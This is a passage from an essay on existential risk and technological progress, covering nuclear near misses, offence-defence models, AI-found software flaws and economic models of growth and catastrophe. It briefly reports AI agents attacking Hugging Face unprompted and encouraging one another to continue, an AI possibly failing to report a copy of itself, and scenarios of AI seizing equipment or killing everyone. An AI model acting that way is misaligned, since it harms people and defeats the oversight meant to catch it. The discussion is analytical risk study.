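On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, who was on board, the exhausted captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped to calm him. Other Soviet veterans have doubted parts of Orlov's story. In Arkhipov's own account, the most dangerous moment came after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired warning shots. People in the White House also disagreed about the overall risk of the crisis. President Kennedy put the chance of war at between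 one in three and even, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy later put the chance of nuclear war at no more than about one in a hundred.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles launched from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, thought that Soviet leaders, with only minutes to decide, would have retaliated if Petrov had reported an attack. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single person could have started or prevented a war, because a launch required confirmation from several sources, including ground radar.

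On 25 January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a rocket off Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, and Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the crews. Officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, and within minutes they could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, called this the most dangerous moment of the missile age. The danger may have been smaller than he suggested, because relations with the United States were fairly good, the alarm involved a single rocket, and the officers had time to correct their mistake.

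If these three were the only serious near misses in 80 years, and each had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, the average risk would be about 0.04% a year. At 10% each it would be about 0.4%, and at one in three it would be 1.25%. All three ended well, but this is only weak evidence for 1% over 10%, because the chance of it would be 97% at 1% each and 73% at 10% each. These are risks of nuclear war, which might not cause the collapse of civilization.

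Archives and interviews can narrow the range. A participant in the discussion of Taylor's post suggests closer study might show that people like Petrov are common in nuclear commands, or that there were more safeguards than the familiar stories mention. It could also reveal incidents that governments have kept secret.

### Counting inventions

Researchers can count inventions instead of years. In *Drawing blanks and winning*, Engler and Fischer (2024) start from Bostrom's urn and try to quantify the catastrophic risk from human ingenuity. A simplified calculation illustrates how hard it is to bound this risk from the record of inventions.

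We can treat each invention as a draw with the same unknown chance of being a black ball, and assume that every value from 0 to 100% seems equally plausible before the first draw. After *n* harmless inventions, the chance that the next one is black is then 1/(*n* + 2), or about one in a million if *n* is a million. But the chance of at least one black ball in the next *n* inventions, which would double the total, is *n*/(2*n* + 1), or almost exactly 50% whether *n* is a thousand or a billion.

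Suppose instead that we had started with a 50% belief that the urn contains no black balls. After a million harmless draws, the chance of a black ball in the next million would be about one in two million. Both calculations use the same record, so the difference comes entirely from what we assumed beforehand.

Inventions that could not have destroyed civilization, such as a new tin opener, provide no evidence about dangerous ones. Adding thousands of them to the count still makes the record look more reassuring.

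### The silent sky

Other civilizations would be a much better sample than one planet's history, but astronomers have found no sign of any. In *Cosmos* (1980), the astronomer Carl Sagan considered whether civilizations usually destroy themselves soon after they develop advanced technology. He roughly estimated that the galaxy would then contain only about ten such civilizations at any time, but millions if even one in a hundred survived this stage.

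The economist Robin Hanson generalized this in the 1990s. He argued that at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilization that spreads visibly across space must be extremely unlikely, and he called this obstacle the Great Filter. Humanity has already passed it if the hard step was the origin of life or of complex cells, but if the hard step is surviving one's own technology, humanity will probably fail. Finding life that had begun independently on Mars would be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy.

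Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord replied in 2018 that the lack of signals from other civilizations needs no special explanation. Estimates of the number of civilizations multiply many factors together, and using a single best guess for each ignores that some are uncertain by many powers of ten. In their illustration, nine factors could each lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If each is set at 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilizations and will almost certainly have at least one. If each factor varies across its whole range, the galaxy has none about 21% of the time, because a few very low values make the product very small. With ranges based on current science, they found a substantial chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe.

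Our failure to detect alien civilizations is only weak evidence that civilizations don't survive their technology, since life may simply be very rare. This argument leaves open how likely a civilization is to survive.

### Why the next technology may be different

The calculation with 0.1% and 2% assumed that the hazard rate stays constant. Suppose instead that it was 0.01% in 1945 and is multiplied by 1.05 each year. Civilization then had a 91% chance of surviving the first 80 years, almost the same as with a constant rate of 0.1%, so the fact that it survived gives us almost no evidence about which of the two is right. But its chance of surviving the next 80 years would be under 1% with the rising rate, compared with 92% with the constant one.

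The evidence from the past 80 years is also narrow, because it covers what a few governments have done with weapons that are very hard to make, partly under arms control treaties. Bostrom notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that no other group is believed to have ever had one. This history is weak evidence about a weapon that thousands of people could make, or about AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

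*State risk* builds up for every year spent at a given level of technology, while *transition risk* comes from moving to a new level. Each year with nuclear weapons adds evidence about the state risk of having them, but not about the transition risk of developing AI that surpasses people at research. Past transitions are some guide to that risk, since people also feared electricity, nuclear power and genetic engineering, and civilization survived all of them. But there have been few transitions of comparable importance, and they differed greatly from one another.

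Risk estimates for a technology that nobody has used yet have to come mainly from theory. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, reportedly would accept at most about a three-in-a-million chance of a global catastrophe. Kent (2004), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds the physical arguments that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere convincing, but cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that number.

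In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that even a careful calculation gives the risk only if its reasoning is correct. Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed. If the risk would be 1% in that case, the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the stated figure.

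## Whether progress supplies its own protection

Many optimists think people have survived because they keep learning how to remove dangers. If that is true, a civilization that gave up research would lose its main protection.

### Deutsch's argument

The physicist David Deutsch makes the most systematic case for this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). His argument has four steps:

1. People with the right knowledge can achieve anything that the laws of physics permit. If some permitted change were impossible no matter what anyone knew, that fact would itself be a law of physics.
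2. People can create this knowledge, because nothing limits what they can come to understand.
3. Physics doesn't make disease, famine or war unavoidable, so they persist only because people don't yet know how to prevent them. In his words, "all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge".
4. New problems will keep arising, and nobody can foresee them all. A society that stops learning will eventually meet one it can't solve.

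On this view, nature is not a safe place to retreat to. Deutsch points out that winter nights in Oxford would kill anyone without clothing or other technology.

The first step applies equally to destruction. If physics permits a way to kill billions with few resources, people with the right knowledge can do it. Deutsch expects open societies to stay ahead of their enemies because they learn faster by criticizing and correcting their ideas. But enemies can use what open societies publish, and learning faster doesn't prevent accidents.

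The third step is also less informative than it sounds. A measles vaccine has existed since 1963, yet measles still kills roughly 100,000 people a year. Deutsch could say that people don't yet know how to get the vaccine to every child, but if every failure of money, politics or will counts as missing knowledge, the claim is true almost by definition and no longer gives us reason to expect that research will help.

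### The record

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker adds evidence that everyday dangers have shrunk. Over the twentieth century, Americans became 96% less likely to die in a car accident, 92% less likely to die in a fire and 95% less likely to die at work. Natural disasters killed about half a million people a year worldwide in the 1920s and about 50,000 a year in the 2010s. Because the population also grew, the risk per person fell by more than 95%.

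Infectious disease killed 797 of every 100,000 Americans in 1900 and 36 in 1980. The rate then rose to 63 by 1995, mainly because of AIDS, before new drugs helped bring it down. This fits Deutsch's view well, since AIDS was a new problem and research made it much less deadly.

These figures mostly describe harms that happen often enough for people to learn from them. They include no civilization-ending catastrophe, and the average could keep falling until the first one occurred. Pinker also doubts that a lone attacker could do enormous damage, because powerful technologies depend on many people cooperating. The attack on Hugging Face weakens that argument because hundreds of AI agents supplied the cooperation.

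### Soluble, but not always in time

Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but testing and manufacturing took most of the year. Vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year of use, according to one estimate, but the World Health Organization puts the pandemic's excess deaths by the end of 2021 at about 15 million. Much of the solution existed at the start of the pandemic, yet millions of people died before it reached them.

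A simple model shows how much this delay matters. Suppose that, on average, each new danger would cause a catastrophe after ten years and a defence takes two years to find and deploy. If both times are random (exponentially distributed), the defence arrives first in five cases out of six. Every danger in this model can be defended against, but for ten dangers, the chance of defending against all ten in time is only 16%.

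If faster research cut the average waits for both the danger and the defence to a tenth, the odds of the defence coming first would stay the same. They improve only if defence speeds up more than danger does. Research does improve the odds against natural threats, because it doesn't make an asteroid arrive sooner. But our species has survived so long that its risk of natural extinction is very unlikely to exceed about 1 in 14,000 a year, and even at that rate, the risk over a century without progress would be only 0.7%. Natural extinction is therefore a weak reason to hurry, much weaker than ordinary disease, which kills millions of people every year.

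In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argues that markets and technology drive each other forward and can solve any material problem, including those that technology creates. He calls deaths that AI could have prevented had it not been delayed "a form of murder". This adds a moral reason not to delay to Deutsch's argument, but it leaves out deaths that hurried AI might cause.

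Jason Crawford founded the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes the study of progress. In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, a chapter of his *Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, he accepts that AI will make the world faster and more complicated, but expects it also to help people cope by making it easier to monitor events, model threats and understand the law. AI systems could check one another's work at little cost, for example by testing code or looking for flaws in a design.

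Those checks work only if the systems make different mistakes. Suppose a checker misses 10% of dangerous errors. Adding a second one with the same miss rate cuts this to 1% if its mistakes are independent, but doesn't help if it misses exactly the same errors. Crawford therefore wants a variety of models, and warns that an AI might not report a copy of itself. That concern seems reasonable, because some of the July agents encouraged one another to continue.

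### Who supplies safety

Nielsen treats safety as something societies can supply more or less of. Markets supply it well when a product quickly and visibly harms the people who buy it, through what Nielsen calls a safety loop. For example, sales of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never recovered after several fatal crashes in the 1950s, and other manufacturers built much safer aircraft.

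The loop often fails when harm is slow, hard to see or spread across people who had no part in the sale. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs, which were much safer for customers. But CFCs damaged the ozone layer, and scientists took decades to understand this. A customer could do almost nothing to protect the ozone layer by buying a different refrigerator, so governments had to act, and did so through the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol.

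Business interests still mattered. Du Pont, the largest maker of CFCs, had started looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and stood to profit from selling them. It hesitated before supporting the change. Nielsen wonders whether the treaties would have been as successful if Du Pont had fought them.

A company that would bear only a small part of the damage it causes may lose money by being careful, as in the race between two developers. Economists often propose taxing such a company for the harm it does to others. Richer societies are also usually willing to pay more for safety, though they still have to agree on what a danger costs.

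Setting a tax to match the harm an activity causes can be very difficult. Nielsen notes that the Obama administration valued the damage from a tonne of carbon emissions at roughly $50, the Trump administration at less than $10 and the Biden administration at over $200. A tax on dangerous AI would be even harder to set, because nobody can measure in advance what a new model might enable, and the correct tax on a system able to wipe out humanity would be practically unlimited.

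AI companies supply the safety that their customers want, such as models that follow instructions and refuse obviously harmful requests, but this does little for people who aren't customers. Nielsen argues that such safety also makes the products more attractive and so speeds up development, including the development of dangerous capabilities.

### Choosing what to speed up

In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, agrees with Andreessen that delaying technology can lead to many deaths. He also accepts that one generation of technology often solves problems caused by the last, but he doesn't think this happens automatically. Air became cleaner, the ozone layer began to recover and solar panels became cheap because people worked deliberately towards those results.

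He therefore proposes *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, which means speeding up the technologies that protect people. His restatement in *d/acc* (2025) gives priority to technologies that make defence easier relative to attack and don't require giving a central authority more power. Stronger encryption and cleaner indoor air meet both conditions. The surveillance tags that Bostrom imagined might make defence easier, but they don't meet the second condition.

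Buterin thinks the two parts belong together because easy defence lets people stay safe without a protector who may never give up power. Where attack is easy, they must either accept such a protector or live with a constant risk of catastrophe.

He illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Air filters slow the disease, pocket testers detect the virus, and 60% of people follow simple advice to wear masks or stay at home. Suppose each infected person would normally infect four others, and filters halve this to two. If 60% of infected people then isolate completely, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks. Filters alone would not be enough, nor would isolation alone, which would leave the average at 1.6. Most of these measures would also work against a new virus.

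Buterin says the best criticism came from people who expect very powerful AI within a few years. They argue that replacing the world's ventilation systems could take decades, so accelerating good technologies may not be enough if nobody slows the dangerous ones. He concedes that regulation may be needed, and he would start with liability. One of his proposals would make equipment owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give companies everywhere a reason to secure their systems.

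Defence also needs funding. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observes that Buterin leaves open which changes to markets would provide it. An online response, *reply to vitalik on d acc*, questions whether social approval alone could keep inventors following d/acc until 2200. Both gaps are serious because d/acc favours the kind of safety that markets undersupply.

### How more effort can help attackers first and defenders later

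The *offence-defence balance* is how easy it is to do harm with a technology compared with preventing that harm. People also use the term for other things, such as how much damage attacks do and how likely war is. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) sensibly suggests that shifting the balance towards defence matters more than deciding which side is ahead.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that the balance can change just because both sides spend more. They compare this to building a wall along a border. Walling off half the border achieves little, because an attacker can go round the wall. Doubling its length closes the gap, so the second half adds far more protection than the first.

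Their software model works in the same way. A program contains *N* flaws. An attacker's effort *A* and a defender's effort *D* are the numbers of flaws each can expect to find. The attacker can use only flaws that the defender has missed, and any given flaw has a chance of (*N* − *D*)/*N* of being one of those. The expected number of usable flaws is therefore

E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

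The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker finds as many | Usable flaws if the attacker finds twice as many, up to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 25 | 19 | 38 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 75 | 19 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At first, more effort helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. After the halfway point, the defender has found so many flaws that the attacker has fewer and fewer left to use, and eventually none, even if the attacker searches twice as hard.

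Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce this pattern. Fully protecting a point must stop any attack there, and the defender must eventually be able to fully protect every point. At lower spending, the attacker must be able to find a gap. Finally, the attack as a whole must succeed if it gets through at any point and fail otherwise.

AI could move both attackers and defenders down the table by making flaws easier to find. It could also help defenders if everyone's tools tend to find the same flaws. But the model assumes that programmers add no new flaws and that defenders deal with every flaw they find. Over the long run, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated searching to favour defenders decisively only if it finds most flaws and finds them faster than new ones are added.

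A low expected number of usable flaws can also hide danger. Suppose both sides find 99 of the 100 flaws. The attacker then has about one usable flaw on average, because there is a 99% chance that the attacker found the one flaw the defender missed. If a single flaw is enough for a catastrophe, fixing 99% of them provides almost no protection against such an attacker.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

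Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has made security flaws much easier to find. In March, Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Exploiting flaws was harder for the model, which produced working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. In April, Mozilla released fixes for 271 flaws that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found.

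That looks like the lower half of the table, where defenders are catching up, but Mythos Preview was also much better at attacking. It produced 181 working attacks in a test similar to one where Opus 4.6 produced two. Anthropic gave the model to selected companies and software maintainers first, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. When Anthropic announced the model, it said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were not yet patched. This was an early count, and maintainers normally get weeks or months to prepare a fix, but it shows that finding flaws had become much faster than repairing them.

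Older figures suggest that repair was already too slow. The security company Mandiant calculated that attackers took an average of five days to exploit newly disclosed flaws in 2023, down from 32 in the previous period it studied. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organizations had fully fixed only about 54% of the known flaws it tracked in devices at the edge of their networks, and that the median repair took 32 days. The two reports cover different flaws, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

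Mozilla's experience is good evidence that a well-staffed organization can fix hundreds of AI-found flaws quickly. It doesn't show that patching is generally faster than exploitation, because a count of patches leaves out flaws that attackers keep secret and computers whose owners never install the fixes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the related point that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only organizations that invest in defence. Leading technology companies will probably do so, but a small hospital with old equipment may not.

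For such organizations, recovering quickly may be more realistic than keeping every attacker out. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), spending on prevention makes break-ins less likely, but only spending on response shortens them. When attacks are cheapest in the model, the best plan puts all the additional money into response. This advice is useful for dealing with stolen files or a disabled website, but much less useful for an attack that does its worst damage in the first minutes.

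More spending does not necessarily favour defenders in the end. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers whose AI can also make defensive AI less effective. The more a defender relies on AI, the more such an attacker gains from undermining it, so an early advantage for defence can shrink as defensive spending grows. This result and Garfinkel and Dafoe's rest on different assumptions, and there is too little evidence so far to tell which will describe AI security better.

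### Where defence looks weak

Missile defence may never reach the stage at which extra spending by both sides helps the defender. In a model that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, each interceptor has the same chance of destroying its target. If that chance is 90% and each missile faces one interceptor, about one missile in an attack of ten gets through. If both sides build a hundred times as many, about a hundred get through, and a single missile with a nuclear warhead could destroy a city. Defenders could in theory fill the sky with interceptors, but these would start to get in one another's way.

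Defense looks weak in biology for a different reason, which is that better knowledge doesn't guarantee that a cure exists or that anyone can find it in time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an excellent AI model of proteins that can't find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker model. Having the best AI would then do little to help the defender.

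Partial controls also leave gaps that attackers can look for. Some companies that make DNA to order belong to an industry consortium whose members screen orders for dangerous sequences. Members account for roughly 80% of production, according to Nielsen, but membership is voluntary and the screening is easy to evade. A determined attacker will use a company outside the consortium, so screening 80% of production doesn't stop 80% of attackers. Nielsen sees such security as a race in understanding, in which screeners have to improve faster than the people trying to evade them.

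Some defences create dangers of their own. A list of the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic helps vaccine makers, but it could also help an attacker choose where to start. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organizations, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax expert who worked on biological defence for the US Army and had helped with the investigation. The last person known to have died of smallpox was a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, who worked above a laboratory that was studying the virus. She died in 1978, a year after vaccination eliminated the disease in the wild.

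## What economic models say about growth and the risk of catastrophe

Research produces both dangers and defences, and it makes people richer, which changes how much they will pay for safety. A few economists have modelled these effects together to work out whether faster growth makes catastrophe more or less likely. In these models, catastrophe usually means extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, which is a higher threshold than the collapse of civilization.

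### How fast risk has to fall

A civilization has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if its yearly hazard rates add up to a finite total. If the total is *X*, that chance is e^(−*X*). The total is infinite if the rate stays constant or falls too slowly.

Suppose the hazard rate, the annual risk that civilization ends, is 0.1% today and falls to half that in 100 years, a third in 200, a quarter in 300, and so on. Civilization then has a 79% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 40% chance of lasting a million, but no chance of lasting forever. If the rate instead falls to a quarter of today's level in 100 years, a ninth in 200, a sixteenth in 300, and so on, the annual risks never add up to more than 0.1, and the chance of lasting forever is about 90%. The two paths would be very hard to tell apart from experience, because the chance of surviving the first century is 93% on the first path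 and 95% on the second.

### Passing through dangerous levels faster

The economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that earlier research was wrong to treat stagnation as perfectly safe. People already have nuclear weapons and can engineer viruses, so stopping at the present level of technology would leave them exposed to its state risk every year.

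An earlier version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), shows that if the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, each level adds its hazard rate multiplied by the time people spend there to the total hazard. For example, a level with a hazard rate of 0.2% a year adds 0.1 if people spend 50 years there, but only 0.05 if they spend 25. If technology eventually becomes safe enough for the total to be finite, moving faster lowers the total. If it never does, the chance of surviving forever is zero with or without a temporary speed-up.

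Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If this happened often enough, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

This argument is about surviving forever, but many people care more about the next few centuries. Suppose stagnation holds the annual hazard rate at 0.1%, while growth raises it permanently to 1%. Catastrophe eventually happens in both cases, but it comes after 1,000 years on average with stagnation and after 100 with growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth can shorten civilization's life expectancy in this way.

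The argument also assumes that everything affecting the risk speeds up together. In one of their counterexamples, the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a second factor, which could represent treaties and institutions that take decades to build. This factor is inversely proportional to the square of time, however fast technology advances. If technology grows with the square root of time, the total risk is finite. If it grows in proportion to time or faster, the total is infinite, so speeding up technology alone from the first rate to the second removes any chance of long-term survival.

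### Richer societies buy more safety

The argument about speed doesn't explain why technology should ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation is that safety is a luxury. In their second model, better technology always raises the hazard rate if policy stays the same, but a planner can lower it by giving up some of the consumption that technology makes possible, for example by banning risky products or paying for systems that detect new diseases.

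When people are poor, extra consumption matters a lot to them, so the planner accepts the danger. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and their future becomes more valuable, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate therefore rises at first and later falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality rose and then fell as countries developed. Some kinds of pollution have followed a similar path. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) suggests that the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy may also reflect a shift towards safety.

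The hazard rate δ in this model is

δ = *k* · *A*^α · *x*^β

Here *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of possible consumption that people actually consume, and *k* is a constant. The exponent α measures how much technology adds to the danger, and β measures how much giving up consumption reduces it. If β is greater than α, people can lower the hazard rate by keeping consumption constant and spending all further gains on safety. Otherwise they can keep the rate from rising only by letting consumption shrink, eventually to almost nothing.

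Survival also depends on a number called γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing as the last. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people have a chance of surviving forever only if γ is greater than 1. At exactly 1, the planner reduces the hazard rate in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the time that has passed. As in the first of the two falling paths, this is too slow to give people a chance of surviving forever.

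In a simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner with γ at 1.5 and growth at 2% a year, the hazard rate is 0.1% today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They also find that expecting faster growth can make people more careful now, because they have a better future to lose.

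The simulation also implies that people would give up much of their possible consumption for safety. In the long run, technology raises possible consumption by 2% a year, but actual consumption grows by only about 0.8%. After two centuries at those rates, the share of possible consumption that people keep would have fallen by about 90%. They would still consume nearly five times as much as when they started, so this may be a reasonable choice, but no society has made a comparable sacrifice to prevent a disaster that had never happened.

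### When new steps are the danger

Moving faster doesn't reduce transition risk in the same way. If each invention carries a fixed chance of catastrophe, like a draw from Bostrom's urn, making the same inventions in half the time leaves the total risk unchanged. But the risk rises with speed if inventors have less time to learn from each invention before making the next.

Suppose technology has to improve by a factor of e², or about 7.4, before civilization leaves a dangerous stage. At a growth rate of *g* this takes 2/*g* years. If state risk is 0.1% a year, it adds 0.001 × 2/*g*, or 0.002/*g*, to the total. If transition risk is 2.5*g*² a year, it adds 2.5*g*² × 2/*g*, or 5*g*. The chance of catastrophe over the whole stage is then

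1 − e^(−(0.002/*g* + 5*g*))

The safest growth rate is 2%. At that rate, the stage lasts 100 years and each kind of risk adds 0.1, so the chance of catastrophe is about 18%. At 1% growth, the chance is about 22% because people spend 200 years in danger. At 4%, they spend only 50 years in danger, but the chance is again about 22% because they take the steps so quickly.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that transition risk rises with the square of the growth rate. The table also gives results for risk proportional to the growth rate (0.05*g* a year) and to its cube (125*g*³ a year).

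| Growth rate | In proportion to growth | With the square | With the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 22% | 20% |
| 2% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 4% | 14% | 22% | 36% |
| 30% | 10% | 78% | Almost 100% |

All three assumptions give a transition risk of 0.1% a year at 2% growth, roughly the rate at which income per person has grown in the richest countries for more than a century, so we can't use that experience to tell which assumption is right. But at 30% growth, which some economists think AI could bring, the chance of catastrophe ranges from 10% to near certainty, depending on the assumption.

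Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, this rate can be finite when transition risk rises more than proportionally with growth, but it stays positive as long as there is any state risk. A positive rate can still be far below the present one, so this doesn't support 2PM's conclusion that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. For example, if the transition risk in the squared case were 16 times as high, the safest growth rate would be 0.5% a year.

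A reader makes another good objection in an online discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*. If the present risk is low and technology must pass through a very dangerous stage before it becomes safe, it may be better not to enter that stage. For example, if the hazard rate today is 0.001% a year and the next stage carries a 20% risk, people could stay where they are for about 22,000 years before facing the same cumulative risk. Someone who wants civilization to last for millions of years might still go on, but most people would probably prefer to wait.

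Faster growth can be safer when a planner responds to danger. In the 2024 version, once people have started to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk unless transition risk rises extremely steeply with growth. With γ at 1.5 and β at 2, transition risk would have to rise with more than the fifth power of the growth rate for the acceleration to raise total risk. This is partly because the model assumes that the same sacrifice protects against every experiment under way at that time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this assumption is realistic for some precautions, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself.

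### The time of perils

If the hazard rate rises and then falls, people alive today may be living through the most dangerous period in history. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, in their 2025 conference slides *Existential Risk and Growth*, attribute this idea of a "time of perils" to Carl Sagan and the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord. Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity's power to destroy itself has grown faster than its wisdom, but that it could reach lasting safety if it survives the next few centuries. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at one in six.

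The philosopher David Thorstad points out that a high risk today is a strong reason to prevent catastrophe only if the risk later falls. If the risk stays at one in six per century, civilization would survive five more centuries on average. Removing all the risk from the present century would raise this to six, a gain of one century. The gain would still be one century if the risk were one in a hundred. But if the danger ends after this century, a civilization that survives until then could last millions of years more.

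Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the time of perils but isn't convinced by it, according to a *Summary* of his *High risk, low reward*. Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model linked risk to consumption, so a society could become safer by consuming less and spending more on protection. Thorstad replies that the most worrying risks probably come from the growth of technology itself, since people could consume much less and still know how to make a dangerous virus.

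Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers him, because the hazard rate now depends directly on the level of technology. This does remove the link he criticized, but they still assume that money can always buy enough safety to outweigh the added danger (β greater than α), which someone who doubts the time of perils would dispute. A few technologies with no workable defence would make the assumption false, so the model shows how the danger could pass without establishing that it will.

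### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for the growth that AI could bring. His answer depends mostly on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which is measured by the risk-aversion parameter γ.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone, and people can stop using it whenever they like. At first, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. If γ is 1, another year of growth brings a gain worth 10% of a year's consumption at each point in time, while the expected loss from the 1% risk is 1% of the value of life, or 6% of a year's consumption, so people keep using AI. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with consumption, and after 40 years the expected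 loss also reaches 10%. By then consumption has grown about 55-fold, and the cumulative risk is about 33%. In *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, published by the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, Jones said he was surprised that people with these preferences would take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

Small changes in the assumptions change the result greatly. If the yearly risk is 2%, the risk outweighs the gain from the start, so people never use AI. If the risk is 1% but γ is 2, they stop using it after four or five years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the cumulative risk is about 4%.

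Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* explains Jones's finding that people might accept much more risk if AI helped them live longer, because longer lives directly offset the danger of dying. The table applies a simplified version of his calculation to a single decision about whether to develop AI. People are assumed to discount the future by 1% a year. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. AI raises growth to 10%. Each cell gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

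| How quickly consumption loses value | Faster growth | Infinite consumption immediately | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 36% | 100% | 59% |
| γ = 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% |

Wealth alone, however great, justifies only a small risk of catastrophe unless γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, is close to 1. But halving the death rate doubles life expectancy, which justifies a risk of more than 25% even when extra consumption adds little to well-being.

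These cutoffs are based only on people alive now and on the assumption that rejecting AI is safe. If rejecting it left a hazard rate of 0.1% a year for a century, and AI would remove that risk, then accepting a risk of up to about 10% from AI would improve the chance of surviving the century, even with no gain in wealth. Jones reaches a different conclusion from Trammell and Aschenbrenner mainly because he assumes that the world is safe without the risky technology, while they assume that it is already in danger.

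Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, take a similar approach to AI that can do all economically valuable work. In their best case, the economy grows about as fast as computing hardware, which has improved by 20–30% a year. In the bad cases, AI kills everyone, either immediately or later, perhaps after acquiring a new capability. They find that a planner with realistic attitudes to risk would pay a great deal to reduce the chance of extinction, and might refuse to develop such AI if some risk remained. Extra wealth can outweigh the risk only if its value can grow without limit. They expect AI to take over the most important decisions permanently, so people who think companies and governments can keep control of their AI systems will find the result less relevant.

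Clancy studies science as a whole, including the possibility that it brings forward a period of greater biological danger. Suppose an extra year of scientific progress makes this period start a year sooner, adding an average of 800,000 deaths from engineered pandemics. Suppose it also lowers the ordinary death rate by a thousandth, saving about 60,000 lives every year. The lives saved would offset the extra deaths in about 13 years, and the progress would keep saving lives afterwards. This reasoning fails if the danger includes extinction, because an extra year of that risk could prevent all future lives.

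#### What safety is worth

In 2025 Jones followed his first paper with *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. Spread over 20 years, that amount would justify spending about 6% of national income every year, if the spending removed the whole risk.

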